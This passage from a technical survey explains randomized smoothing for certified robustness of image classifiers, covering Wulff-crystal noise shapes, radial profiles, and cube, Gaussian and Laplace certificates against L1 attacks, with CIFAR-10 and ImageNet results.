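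Together, the steps give a chain for every competitor S:

worst rate of S ≥ average rate of S ≥ average rate of the crystal = worst rate of the crystal.

The bound on surface energy also yields the value of the optimum. At volume 1 the lowest possible rate is

Φ = (d/2) × Vol(Z)^(1/d).

For L1, the crystal is a cube of side 2/d, so its volume is (2/d)^d and Φ is 1. For L-infinity in two dimensions, the diamond has area 2 and Φ is √2. In three dimensions, the dodecahedron has volume 2 and Φ is 1.5 times the cube root of 2, or about 1.89. These values match the rates calculated from the shadows.

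A noise with nearly the lowest rate must also be shaped much like the crystal. *A strong form of the quantitative Wulff inequality* (2015) bounds how far a body can differ from the crystal when its surface energy exceeds the minimum by a given amount. The bound covers both the volume where the two bodies don't overlap and how much their boundaries oscillate relative to each other. The worst rate is never below the average rate, so a uniform noise whose Φ is close to optimal has a surface energy close to the minimum, and the result applies to it in any fixed dimension.

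### What the assumptions do

The argument uses the interchangeability of the vertices only in the fourth step, but the conclusion can fail without it. Suppose we add two vertices to the L1 ball in the plane, at (0.51, 0.51) and (−0.51, −0.51), so that they protrude very slightly from two of its edges. No linear map that permutes the six vertices sends (1, 0) to (0.51, 0.51). The recipe gives equal weight to all three pairs of opposite vertices and produces a hexagon. At area 1, the hexagon has a worst rate of 1.06, while an axis-aligned square has a worst rate of 1.02. The hexagon still has the lowest average rate, because its much lower rate for the new pair outweighs its higher rate along the axes.

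Weighting the vertices repairs the recipe in this example. The first three steps of the proof work for any weighted average, and the fourth needs only that the resulting crystal reaches its highest rate at every vertex with positive weight. If the new pair gets about 4% as much weight as each axis pair, the hexagon becomes almost square and has a rate of 1.0002 at all six vertices. The chain of inequalities then proves that this hexagon is the best shape.

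Finite perimeter ensures that the rate and the surface energy exist. A region bounded by a Koch snowflake, a fractal curve of infinite length, has finite area, but some small shifts gain an arbitrarily large amount of probability per unit of shift length. Requiring finite perimeter therefore excludes only shapes that would make poor noise.

The restriction to infinitesimal shifts matters more. Among uniform noises, the crystal gives the largest radius that the differential method can guarantee at every ρ, but another shape's exact radius may be larger than its guaranteed one. For the disc and the square in the plane, using exact radii narrows the gap but does not change which shape is better. The theorem does not rule out another shape doing better than the crystal for some norm and some large shift.

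The theorem compares shapes of equal volume, but a fair comparison of noises holds σ fixed. For L2, fixing σ instead of volume only increases the crystal's advantage. The L2 crystal is a ball, which has the smallest σ of all shapes with a given volume. It can therefore be scaled up more than any other shape before reaching the same σ, and scaling up lowers the rate.

For L1, the thin rods used to derive the shadow formula give a direct answer. Let ℓ be the length of the rod that passes through a random point of a convex set S, parallel to one of the axes.

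- The shadow along that axis divided by the volume of S is the average of 1/ℓ. This is the rate for a unit shift along the axis.
- Along each rod the noise is uniform and has variance ℓ²/12, so the mean square of that coordinate is at least the average of ℓ²/12.
- By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1/ℓ is at least 1 divided by the root mean square of ℓ.

The rate along the axis is therefore at least 1/(√12 × s), where s is the root mean square noise on that coordinate. At least one coordinate has s at most σ, so Φ is at least 1/(√12 × σ), about 0.289/σ. A cube attains this value because all its rods have the same length. The cube is thus the best shape against L1 shifts among uniform noises on convex sets, at equal σ as well as at equal volume.

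### Which norms the theorem covers

The exact form of Yang and colleagues' theorem requires B to be a full-dimensional polytope that is symmetric about the origin and whose symmetries can map any vertex to any other. The L1 and L-infinity balls meet these conditions in every dimension. Swapping two coordinates, flipping a sign, or doing both maps any vertex of the L1 ball to any other, and sign flips are enough for the L-infinity ball.

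The proof also works for the L2 ball, although it is not a polytope. The average over finitely many vertices becomes an average over the sphere, whose points are all interchangeable under rotation. This is why Yang and colleagues include L2 in the informal version of their theorem.

The other Lp balls in two or more dimensions fall outside it. When p is strictly between 1 and infinity, every point of the surface is an extreme point and so acts as a vertex. Unless p is 2, the only linear maps that preserve the ball are those that permute coordinates and change signs. None of these maps sends a point on an axis to a point on a diagonal, so the fourth step fails. A different weighting of the surface might restore it, as in the hexagon example, but one would have to find that weighting and check the rates for each p.

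The theorem does cover some norms that treat pixels unequally. Suppose that the norm multiplies the size of the change to each pixel i by a weight aᵢ and adds up the results, and that the attacker's total may not exceed 1. The norm ball is a stretched cross-polytope with vertices at distance 1/aᵢ along the axes. A linear map that swaps two axes and rescales them makes these vertices interchangeable, and the segments add up to a box whose side along axis i is proportional to 1/aᵢ. The best uniform noise is therefore widest on the pixels with the smallest weights. Densities with crystal-shaped level sets are optimal in the same sense when the base classifier is right only slightly more than half the time.

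## From a shape to a full noise distribution

Uniform noise has only one level set, so the shape and size of that set describe the noise completely. Most other noises have a density that varies from point to point, so their designer has to choose both the shape of every level set and the radial profile, which is how fast the density falls from one level set to the next. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about each choice.

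### The theorem for densities

The theorem about shape compares densities that are level-equivalent, meaning that their superlevel sets have equal volume at every height t. If the density is a landscape, one may redraw each contour line as long as it encloses the same area, and the height of the peak stays the same.

Suppose that the attacker's norm ball meets the symmetry conditions of the theorem for uniform noise. Then, among all even densities that are level-equivalent to a given one, Φ(1/2) is lowest for the density whose superlevel sets are all copies of the Wulff crystal centred at the origin. The proof cuts the density into thin layers and treats each layer like uniform noise:

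1. For an even density q, Φ(1/2) is half the integral of |v·∇q| for the worst vertex v of the norm ball. The worst vertex is at least as bad as the average vertex, so Φ(1/2) is at least half the integral of h(∇q), where h is the average over vertices from the recipe for the crystal.
2. The coarea formula converts an integral over space into an integral over contours. Where the density is steep, h(∇q) is large, but the contours are close together in the same proportion. The steepness cancels, and only the direction of the slope matters. The integral of h(∇q) therefore equals the surface energy E(U_t) of the superlevel set U_t, added up over all heights t.
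3. By the isoperimetric theorem, each U_t has at least as much surface energy as a crystal of equal volume. Level-equivalence fixes these volumes, so every density in the comparison has the same lower bound.
4. The density with concentric crystals attains this bound, for the same reason that the crystal does among uniform noises.

The lowest possible value is

Φ(1/2) = (d/2) × Vol(Z)^(1/d) × ∫ Vol(U_t)^((d−1)/d) dt, over all t > 0.

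For uniform noise on a set of volume 1, the integral is 1 and the formula gives the optimum from the previous section.

This proof requires a density with an integrable gradient. Yang and colleagues extend the theorem to densities of bounded variation, which can have jumps of finite total size. This class includes uniform noise, smooth noise and mixtures of the two.

The restriction to even densities matters because a lopsided density can have its highest growth rate at some p other than 1/2, so its Φ(1/2) may be low even though Φ is high nearby. Without the restriction, the same argument shows that the crystal-shaped density has the lowest maximum of Φ over all p.

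### The limits of the comparison

Because the theorem concerns only Φ(1/2), we can use it to rank noises only when ρ is just above 1/2. At higher ρ the ranking can reverse. This happens for Laplace noise against L1 changes, because its Φ(1/2) is high but its growth rate shrinks in proportion to p.

The theorem does not rank cube noise against Laplace noise either, because the two are not level-equivalent at any scale. The superlevel sets of cube noise are all the same cube, while those of Laplace noise grow without limit as the height falls.

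Changing the shape of the level sets can also change σ, as it can for uniform noise. An example shows how to separate this effect from the effect of the shape itself.

### Rearranging Laplace noise into cubes

Laplace noise with scale 1 has the density 2^(−d) exp(−‖x‖₁), where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coordinates. Its superlevel sets are cross-polytopes, while the Wulff crystal for L1 is a cube. The rearrangement takes three steps:

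1. The superlevel set on which ‖x‖₁ is at most s has volume (2s)^d / d!.
2. A cube of half-width a has volume (2a)^d. The volumes agree if a = s/c, where c is the d-th root of d!.
3. On the surface of this cube, the new density must have the height that the old one had at ‖x‖₁ = s. Since s = ca, the new density is 2^(−d) exp(−c‖x‖∞).

This is the cube-shaped exponential density from the section on growth rates, with λ = 1/c. Its Φ(1/2) is c/(2d), compared with 1/2 for Laplace noise, so for ρ just above 1/2 the rearrangement multiplies the L1 radius by d/c. The cube and the cross-polytope differ by the same factor in the table of shadows, because the rearrangement improves every layer of the density equally.

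In the plane, the rearrangement rotates the noise by 45 degrees, so the radius grows by 41% while σ stays the same. In higher dimensions, σ grows too, and the last column of the table corrects for this.

| Dimension d | Gain in L1 radius near ρ = 1/2 | Increase in σ | Gain at equal σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | none | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.21 | 4% | 2.13 |
| 3,072 | 2.71 | 11% | 2.45 |
| Limit | e ≈ 2.72 | 11% | √6 ≈ 2.45 |

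Most of the gain thus comes from the shape. The gain holds only near ρ = 1/2, and at equal σ, Laplace noise gives a larger certified radius once ρ exceeds about 0.94.

### Choosing the radial profile

Two noises with the same crystal-shaped contours but different profiles are never level-equivalent, so the density theorem can't be used to choose between them. Yang and colleagues compare them at a fixed spread instead, in their theorem about profiles.

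For a noise vector δ, let s be the factor by which one must scale the Wulff crystal to bring its surface to δ. For a cube of half-width 1, s is the largest absolute coordinate of δ, and for a ball of radius 1 it is the Euclidean length. If the level sets are crystals, the density is proportional to exp(−ψ(s)) for some function ψ. The theorem gives the bound

Φ(1/2) ≥ (d − 1) × C / (root mean square of s),

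where C depends only on the crystal. For a given crystal, the root mean square of s is proportional to σ, so the bound limits how low Φ(1/2) can go at a fixed noise level. It also holds with the plain average of s, or another power mean, as the measure of spread.

The proof combines two inequalities. The relative slope of the density is ψ′(s) times a factor that depends only on direction, so Φ(1/2) equals C times the average of |ψ′(s)|. Integration by parts shows that this average is at least d − 1 times the average of 1/s, with equality if the density never increases away from the centre. The average of 1/s is in turn at least 1 divided by the root mean square of s, with equality only if s is constant.

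No density satisfies both conditions for equality, because putting all the noise on a single surface would require the density to rise between the center and that surface. But in high dimensions, many noise distributions come close to satisfying both. The volume at distance s grows like s^(d−1), which makes small distances very unlikely, and the falling density makes large ones very unlikely too. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and d = 3,072, the length of the noise vector has a mean of 55.4 and a standard deviation of only 0.7.

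Yang and colleagues measure the remaining slack for this Gaussian by multiplying the average length by the average inverse length. The product is 1.00016, so no other round noise with the same average length can lower Φ(1/2) by more than 0.016%. If σ is held equal instead, the limit is 0.024%. Uniform noise on a crystal, a limiting case of the theorem, has even less slack, at most about two parts in ten million at this dimension.

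The theorem implies that a profile is poor if it scatters the noise over many distances. Yang and colleagues' formulas for cube-shaped noise show how much this reduces the guaranteed radius. The next table gives the guaranteed L1 radius at d = 3,072, relative to uniform cube noise with the same σ. The ratios hold for ρ up to about 0.9998.

| Density, up to a constant | Relative L1 radius |
|---|---|
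| Uniform on a cube | 1 |
| exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | 0.9995 |
| (1 + ‖x‖∞/λ)^(−a), with a = d + 100 | 0.985 |
| (1 + ‖x‖∞/λ)^(−a), with a = d + 10 | 0.85 |
| ‖x‖∞^(−j) exp(−‖x‖∞/λ), with j = 2,972 | 0.985 |
| ‖x‖∞^(−j) exp(−‖x‖∞/λ), with j = 3,070 | 0.41 |

The plain exponential barely reduces the radius. A power law reduces it more as its tail gets heavier. The densities in the last two rows have an extra factor that makes them infinite at the origin. With j = 2,972, most of the noise still lies at similar distances from the origin, but with j = 3,070 the distances vary widely and the radius drops by more than half.

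The exponential has one advantage over uniform noise. Its certified radius grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, while the radius for uniform noise cannot exceed the cube's half-width. But this growth begins only at ρ = 1 − 1/(2d), or about 0.9998 here, and 100,000 samples are barely enough to establish a higher ρ.

Experiments with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, agree with these calculations. After searching for the best exponents, Yang and colleagues found that cube-shaped exponential and power-law noises matched the certified accuracy of uniform cube noise against L1 changes but did not exceed it. Two noises without cubical level sets did worse: an exponential with cross-polytope contours and a heavy-tailed noise drawn independently for each pixel value. They conclude that the tail matters less than the shape of the level sets.

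### Round noise against L2 changes

For L2, the two theorems together show that when ρ is just above 1/2 and d = 3,072, no even noise can certify a radius more than about 0.024% larger than that of Gaussian noise with the same σ. Rearranging the superlevel sets of any even density into balls of equal volume cannot raise Φ(1/2), by the density theorem, and cannot raise σ, because a ball has the smallest σ for its volume. The profile theorem then limits the radius that the resulting round density can certify.

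Profiles that are equally good at ρ = 1/2 can still differ at higher ρ. Uniform noise on a ball has almost the same Φ(1/2) as Gaussian noise. But at σ = 1 and ρ = 0.99, its L2 radius is about 1.32, against 2.33 for the Gaussian, because some of the shifted noise lands beyond the ball's sharp edge, where the measured ρ does not constrain the classifier. Yang and colleagues observe more generally that a heavier tail increases the radius at high ρ, as long as the noise stays concentrated around one level set.

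Yang and colleagues tested round noise with different tails from the Gaussian's on CIFAR-10, using power laws and exponential densities with other exponents. The best of each family matched the Gaussian but did not surpass it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the same three families of round noise as baselines.

Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, explain why the exponent makes so little difference. They studied densities proportional to exp(−‖x‖₂^η) after scaling them to equal σ. Gaussian noise has η = 2. If d is much larger than η, the noise lies almost entirely near a sphere of radius σ√d, and the relation between ρ and the certified radius r becomes

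ρ = the probability that the first coordinate of a random point on that sphere is below r.

The right-hand side no longer contains the exponent η. As d grows, the right-hand side approaches the probability that a normal variable with standard deviation σ is below r, which is the Gaussian certificate. The approximation fails if η is comparable to d, and as η tends to infinity the noise becomes uniform on a ball.

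In their tests on ImageNet, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.0 was 37.9% for η = 1 and 38.0% for η = 2, 4 and 8. These figures use double sampling, a certificate that measures how often the base classifier is right under a second noise distribution as well as the first. Shu and colleagues report a similar pattern for the ordinary certificate.

*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) searches numerically for a better noise and reaches a different conclusion. Its method estimates a radius for any continuous density and then tunes the density's parameters. The paper reports that Gaussian noise is not optimal for L2, nor Laplace noise for L1, and that tuning improves overall performance by up to 38.78% over earlier methods. Performance here is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, with the best noise level chosen at each radius. A noise can score higher on this measure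 because the network classifies better under it, even if the certificate at a given ρ is no larger. The method also finds the radius by searching for the smallest harmful shift, so the reported radius will be too large if the search misses that shift.

*Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) separates these two effects. It varies the exponent β in a density proportional to exp(−|x/α|^β) at σ = 1, and finds that exponents smaller than those of Laplace (β = 1) and Gaussian (β = 2) noise give a better trade-off between radius and accuracy. But in its comparison of certificates at equal variance, Gaussian noise generally gives larger radii than Laplace or Pareto noise for most values of ρ. Any advantage of the smaller exponents would then have to come from a higher ρ in the trained network, which neither of Yang and colleagues' theorems addresses.

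### The case for noise concentrated at the centre

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) challenge concentrated noise most directly, in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*. They regard it as a defect that Gaussian noise gathers around a thin shell. They argue that a network should be most accurate on images close to the original, but that Gaussian noise almost never produces such images in high dimensions.

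They remedy this by multiplying the Gaussian density by ‖x‖₂^(−k), which makes it infinite at the origin. The probability density of the noise's length r is then proportional to r^(d−1−k) exp(−r²/(2τ²)), where τ is the scale of the Gaussian factor. Gaussian noise in d − k dimensions has the same length distribution. Choosing k close to d therefore cancels most of the factor r^(d−1) that concentrates the noise in a shell. For L1, they multiply the Laplace density by ‖x‖₁^(−k).

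Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect for d = 100, where raising k brings the noise closer to the centre on average but hardly changes the spread of its length. Narrowing an ordinary Gaussian also brings the noise closer, but it reduces that spread. They expect the closer noise to improve accuracy and the wider spread to preserve robustness.

They tested the noises on networks that other researchers had trained with Laplace or Gaussian noise. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

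| Norm and dataset | Laplace or Gaussian noise | Centre-concentrated noise |
|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 34% |
| L1, ImageNet | 41% | 42% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 23% | 25% |
| L2, ImageNet | 37% | 39% |

At the other radii they tested, the gains were also small, between one and four points. Some of the improvement may come from tuning k, a parameter the baselines lack.

The profile theorem contradicts the robustness part of the argument. At a fixed average length, a wider spread of lengths raises the average of 1/s and therefore Φ(1/2). If k is so large that only 12 effective dimensions remain, Φ(1/2) is about 7% higher than for a Gaussian with the same σ. The accuracy part could still be right. If a real network has a sufficiently higher ρ under centre-concentrated noise, the certified radius may grow even though the certificate at each ρ is worse.

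Yang and colleagues looked for such an effect and did not find it. They call the idea the "soap-bubble hypothesis", after the title of an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. In their calculations for d = 3,072 and σ = 1, making the density infinite at the origin only reduced the certified radii. On CIFAR-10 they searched over the strength of the central peak, and even the best setting did no better than the Gaussian. They also tested whether a network trained on one noise might classify more accurately under another that is easier to filter out. At σ = 0.5, every network was most accurate under the noise it was trained on.

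Centre-concentrated noise has a stronger theoretical case if the certificate can use more information than ρ. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two-noise certificate mentioned above, in which the second noise is the first noise cut off outside a ball. Suppose the base classifier is always right on noisy images inside a ball that captures a fixed share of Gaussian noise. If the first noise is centre-concentrated with at most 30 effective dimensions, the method then certifies an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large d. Under the same assumption, a certificate based on ρ alone gives a radius that does not grow with d.

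Li and colleagues found evidence that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy the assumption on a significant portion of inputs. Shu and colleagues then tested how much centre-concentrated noise helps in practice. They multiplied exp(−‖x‖₂^η) by a strong central peak, which left 12 effective dimensions on CIFAR-10. They certified with double sampling. They trained the networks on centre-concentrated noise with η = 2, so the comparison should favour that noise over the Gaussian. In the table, the relative spread is the standard deviation of the noise's length divided by its average length, calculated from the density.

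| Noise | Relative spread of length | Certified accuracy at L2 radius 1.0 | At radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-concentrated, η = 0.25 | 60% | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| Centre-concentrated, η = 1 | 29% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Centre-concentrated, η = 2 | 21% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
| Centre-concentrated, η = 8 | 12% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Gaussian | 1.3% | 21.5% | 6.8% |

Certified accuracy rises as the lengths become more alike, the direction the profile theorem predicts near ρ = 1/2. Under Li and colleagues' assumption, Shu and colleagues' theory favours exponents below 2, but their experiments show the opposite. They attribute this to real networks not fully satisfying the assumption. They expect the Gaussian's certified accuracy to be an upper limit for centre-concentrated noise, even with double sampling.

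## Cube, Gaussian and Laplace noise against L1 shifts: the certificates compared

The theorems on shape and profile rank noises only when ρ is just above 1/2. But cube, Gaussian and Laplace noise all have exact certificates against an L1 attacker, so a designer can compare them at every ρ.

### Three exact radii

Take cube noise of half-width λ, and let the attacker shift the input by v. A point of the shifted cube lies outside the original cube only if at least one of its coordinates does. For coordinate i, this has probability |vᵢ|/(2λ). The chance that it happens anywhere is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is ‖v‖₁/(2λ). The error therefore rises from 1 − ρ to at most 1 − ρ + ‖v‖₁/(2λ), and it stays below one half as long as ‖v‖₁ is less than

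R = 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

This holds for shifts of any size. The sum is exact when the attacker changes a single pixel value, so no larger radius is possible. Spreading the same L1 budget over several values pushes out less of the cube, which helps the defender. With λ = 1, changing one value by 0.6 pushes out 30% of the cube, compared with 27.8% for two changes of 0.3 and 25.9% for an even spread over 3,072 values.

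Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived this radius as a warm-up example in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. They mainly studied attacks that alter a limited number of input features, and they called the cube-noise radius "inadequate" because it can never exceed λ. Levine and Feizi (2021) note in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* that the result first appeared without experiments. Their slightly more general version is that, under cube noise, the probability of any class changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of L1 shift.

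For Gaussian noise, the L1 radius follows from the L2 radius that Cohen and colleagues proved. The L2 length of a change is never more than its L1 size, and the two are equal when only one pixel value changes. The L1 radius is therefore also

R = σ z(ρ),

where z(ρ) is the normal quantile, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ρ.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖₁/λ). For a shift along the first axis, its relative slope is 1/λ wherever the first coordinate is positive and −1/λ wherever it is negative. A region of probability p, with p at most one half, can lie entirely on the positive side, so the growth rate is Φ(p) = p/λ. The differential method then gives

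R = λ ∫ dp/p, from 1 − ρ to 1/2, which equals −λ log(2(1 − ρ)).

Yang and colleagues credit this formula to Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019). It follows from the triangle inequality. A shift of L1 size r multiplies the density at any point by at most exp(r/λ), so it multiplies the error, 1 − ρ, by at most the same factor. The radius is the value of r at which this bound, (1 − ρ)exp(r/λ), reaches one half.

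### One coordinate decides

All three radii are cases of one theorem by Yang and colleagues. If the coordinates of the noise are independent and share a symmetric log-concave density, the L1 radius is the number R for which one coordinate is below R with probability ρ. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels.

The worst base classifier is also the same for all three noises. It gives the wrong class whenever the value of one particular pixel exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to produce the measured ρ, shifting that pixel by R raises the error to exactly one half. No proof based on ρ alone could certify a larger radius, so any difference between the three radii comes from the noises themselves.

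The theorem also covers noises between these three. If each coordinate has a density proportional to exp(−|x/λ|^k), then k = 1 is Laplace noise, k = 2 is Gaussian noise, and the noise approaches a uniform cube as k grows. At σ = 1, k = 4 gives a radius of 0.31 at ρ = 0.6 and 2.02 at ρ = 0.99, both between the values for the Gaussian and the cube.

"Exact" here assumes that the certificate knows only ρ and that the attacker may use the whole L1 ball. Neither assumption quite fits image classification:

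- **More than two classes.** If the runner-up class has a probability well below 1 − ρ, the true radius is larger. By Levine and Feizi's version of the theorem, the cube-noise radius is λ times the gap between the top two classes. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and σ = 1, this radius is 0.69 instead of 0.35, and the corresponding Gaussian radius is 0.55 instead of 0.25. Lee and colleagues warn that such bounds are hard to obtain by sampling.
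- **Limited pixel values.** An image whose values must lie between 0 and 1 cannot have one of them changed by 4, although the worst case for an L1 radius of 4 is exactly such a change. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* uses this limit to certify significantly more, with the same classifiers and the same noise.

The simple formulas for cube, Gaussian and Laplace noise remain the usual starting point. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists all three and extends them to noise whose width varies by pixel. The guaranteed L1 radius is then the usual radius multiplied by the smallest per-pixel scale factor.

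### The comparison at equal noise level

Uniform noise between −λ and λ has variance λ²/3, and Laplace noise has variance 2λ². To give each noise the same σ, set λ = √3σ for the cube and λ = σ/√2 for Laplace noise. The radii become

- cube: 2√3σ(ρ − 1/2), or about 3.46σ(ρ − 1/2);
- Gaussian: σ z(ρ);
- Laplace: −0.71σ log(2(1 − ρ)).

At σ = 1 they compare as follows:

| ρ | Cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
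|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

The order of the radii at the bottom of the table is the reverse of the order at the top. Cube noise has its largest relative advantage over Laplace noise, a factor of √6, near ρ = 1/2. Its absolute lead over Laplace noise peaks at about 0.39σ, near ρ = 0.80. The Gaussian overtakes the cube at ρ ≈ 0.933. Laplace noise overtakes the cube at ρ ≈ 0.943 and the Gaussian at ρ ≈ 0.954. The Gaussian therefore has the largest radius only between 0.933 and 0.954, where it leads the next best by at most 3%.

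By the theorem above, if ρ is drawn uniformly at random between 1/2 and 1, the radius R has the same distribution as the absolute value of one noise coordinate. The mean square of R over this range is therefore σ² for every noise the theorem covers, so a noise that certifies a larger radius than another at some values of ρ must certify a smaller one at others.

A certificate can also protect against some changes larger than its L1 radius. At ρ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the cube has a slightly larger L1 radius than the Gaussian, but the Gaussian certificate covers a whole L2 ball. That ball includes changes of L1 size up to 71 if the attacker spreads them evenly over 3,072 pixel values. Cube noise guarantees stability against such changes only up to an L1 size of about 1.77. A user who also cares about evenly spread changes may prefer the Gaussian even where the table shows a larger L1 radius for the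 cube.

### Why the ranking reverses

The certificates cross because the worst region gains probability at different rates under each noise. At σ = 1, it gains a constant 0.289 per unit of shift under cube noise, however small the region is. Under Laplace noise, it gains in proportion to its probability p, at a rate of 1.41p, so a small error grows slowly at first and then faster, doubling with every 0.49 of shift. Gaussian noise lies in between.

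The table divides the attacker's path from ρ = 0.99 into stages and gives the L1 distance the attacker needs for each stage at σ = 1.

| Rise in error | Cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 0.31 | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| From 10% to 20% | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| From 20% to 50% | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Whole path | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Laplace noise gains its advantage while the error is small, especially in the first stage. If the base classifier already errs on 20% of the noisy copies, only the last stage remains, and cube noise gives the largest radius. The error grows equally fast under cube and Laplace noise when it is about 20%, but Laplace noise gives a larger radius than cube noise only if the initial error is below 6%. Above that, its gain at small errors doesn't make up for the distance it loses in the last stage.

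The density of a single coordinate shows the same trade-off. For each of these noises, Φ(p) is the height of that density at the point with probability p to its right. The uniform density is low in the middle but stays at the same height up to the edge. The Laplace density peaks almost two and a half times as high, so errors near one half grow quickly, but its long thin tail makes small errors grow slowly.

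### The cap on cube noise

With cube noise, the certified L1 radius is at most the cube's half-width, √3σ, even if the base classifier is correct on every noisy copy. If an attacker shifts one pixel value by that much, half of the shifted noise falls outside the original cube, where ρ gives no information about the classifier's predictions.

The formulas for Gaussian and Laplace noise have no such cap, but sampling still limits their radii. If all n noisy copies receive the same class, the lower confidence bound that Cohen and colleagues use is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure probability. With α = 0.001, this limits the L1 radius as follows, in multiples of σ:

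| Noisy copies | Cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.72 | 2.70 | 3.52 |
| 100,000 | 1.73 | 3.81 | 6.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 4.35 | 7.91 |

On inputs that the base classifier nearly always gets right, the certified radius for cube noise is almost as large with 2,000 samples as with many more. Laplace noise loses close to half of its maximum radius when only 2,000 samples are used.

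Because of the cap, cube noise must be very wide to certify large radii. An L1 radius of 4 requires σ of at least 4/√3, or about 2.31. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise that wide shifts each pixel by up to four times the full brightness range. With 100,000 copies, the minimum σ for the same radius is about 1.05 for Gaussian noise and 0.64 for Laplace noise.

Yang and colleagues' basic set of noise levels ended at σ = 1.5, where cube noise cannot certify a radius above 2.6. They therefore added eight levels from 1.75 to 3.5 for noises with cubic contours, though only the top five of these can reach a radius of 4.

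These minimum noise levels are of little practical use because they require the classifier to be right on almost every noisy copy. The next table gives the ρ needed to certify a radius of 4 with each noise at more realistic levels.

| Noise level σ | Cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | impossible | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| 2.5 | 0.962 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| 3.5 | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.901 |

Cube noise cannot certify the radius at σ = 1.5, but at σ = 3.5 its requirement for certifying it is the weakest of the three. The cap is thus a reason to widen the cube, and it rules out cube noise only if the network cannot classify accurately under noise that wide.

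### Choosing by the values of ρ

If a network reaches the same ρ under all three noises, cube noise certifies the largest L1 radius when ρ is below about 0.93, and Laplace noise does when ρ is above about 0.95. Between these values, the three radii are so close that the choice of noise hardly matters.

A designer who wants high certified accuracy at a given radius r can choose the noise by comparing r with σ. At a fixed σ, each noise certifies the images whose ρ exceeds its threshold for r. When r is below about 1.5σ, cube noise has the lowest threshold, so it certifies every image that the other two would, provided each image has the same ρ under all three. When r is above about 1.7σ, Laplace noise has the lowest threshold. Choosing the noise separately for each image, based on its measured ρ, would need a further proof to be safe, because an attack might change which noise the system picks.

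The rule fails if the network classifies better under one noise than under another. At σ = 1, for example, an image with ρ = 0.95 under Laplace noise has a radius of 1.63, and cube noise would need a ρ of at least 0.97 to match it. The formulas allow such a difference, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments cube noise gave higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise at every radius from 0.5 to 4.

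## Cube noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and where its gain comes from

The gain from cube noise on real images depends on the ρ that trained networks reach under each noise, which only an experiment can measure. Yang and colleagues compared the noises on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same type of network for every noise within each dataset.

### The experiment

The CIFAR-10 model was a Wide ResNet 40-2, with 40 layers, trained for 120 passes through the training images. The ImageNet model was a ResNet-50, with 50 layers, trained for 30 passes. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and so process neighbouring pixels together.

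They trained the network with noise augmentation. Each time an image x came up, they added fresh noise δ and adjusted the network to give the correct class of x a higher probability on x + δ. The noise had the same shape and level σ as the noise used later for certification. They certified images by the usual sampling procedure, with 64 noisy copies for the first guess of the class.

They trained a separate network at each of seven noise levels (σ = 0.15, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5) and reported the highest certified accuracy among these networks at each radius. The resulting curve is the upper envelope of the individual curves, so in general no single network matches it at every radius.

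| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace noise | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, cube noise | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace noise | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, cube noise | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |

Cube noise also did clearly better than Gaussian noise on both datasets. Its L1 certificates were the best in 2020, though later methods have overtaken them. The Laplace baseline seems to have been fair, because Yang and colleagues used noise augmentation alone and matched the results of Teng, Lee and Yuan, who had used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

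The CIFAR-10 results for cube noise are easy to reproduce. Levine and Feizi retrained all the networks with the released code and came within 1.5 percentage points of every published figure. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so small differences on ImageNet could be due to chance.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) include both noises as baselines for their own method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Their CIFAR-10 figures are close to the originals. On ImageNet at radius 2, they report 37.7% for cube noise and 26.5% for Laplace noise, so cube noise leads by 11 points, down from 16 in the original results.

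### Noise levels that only cube-shaped noises received

Yang and colleagues added eight noise levels, up to σ = 3.5, for noises with cubic contours. These levels get around the cap on the cube's radius but make the comparison uneven. Laplace noise has no such cap, but it might also have gained from wider noise. The ρ it needs for a given radius falls as σ rises, so more images might reach that threshold, unless the wider noise reduces their ρ too much.

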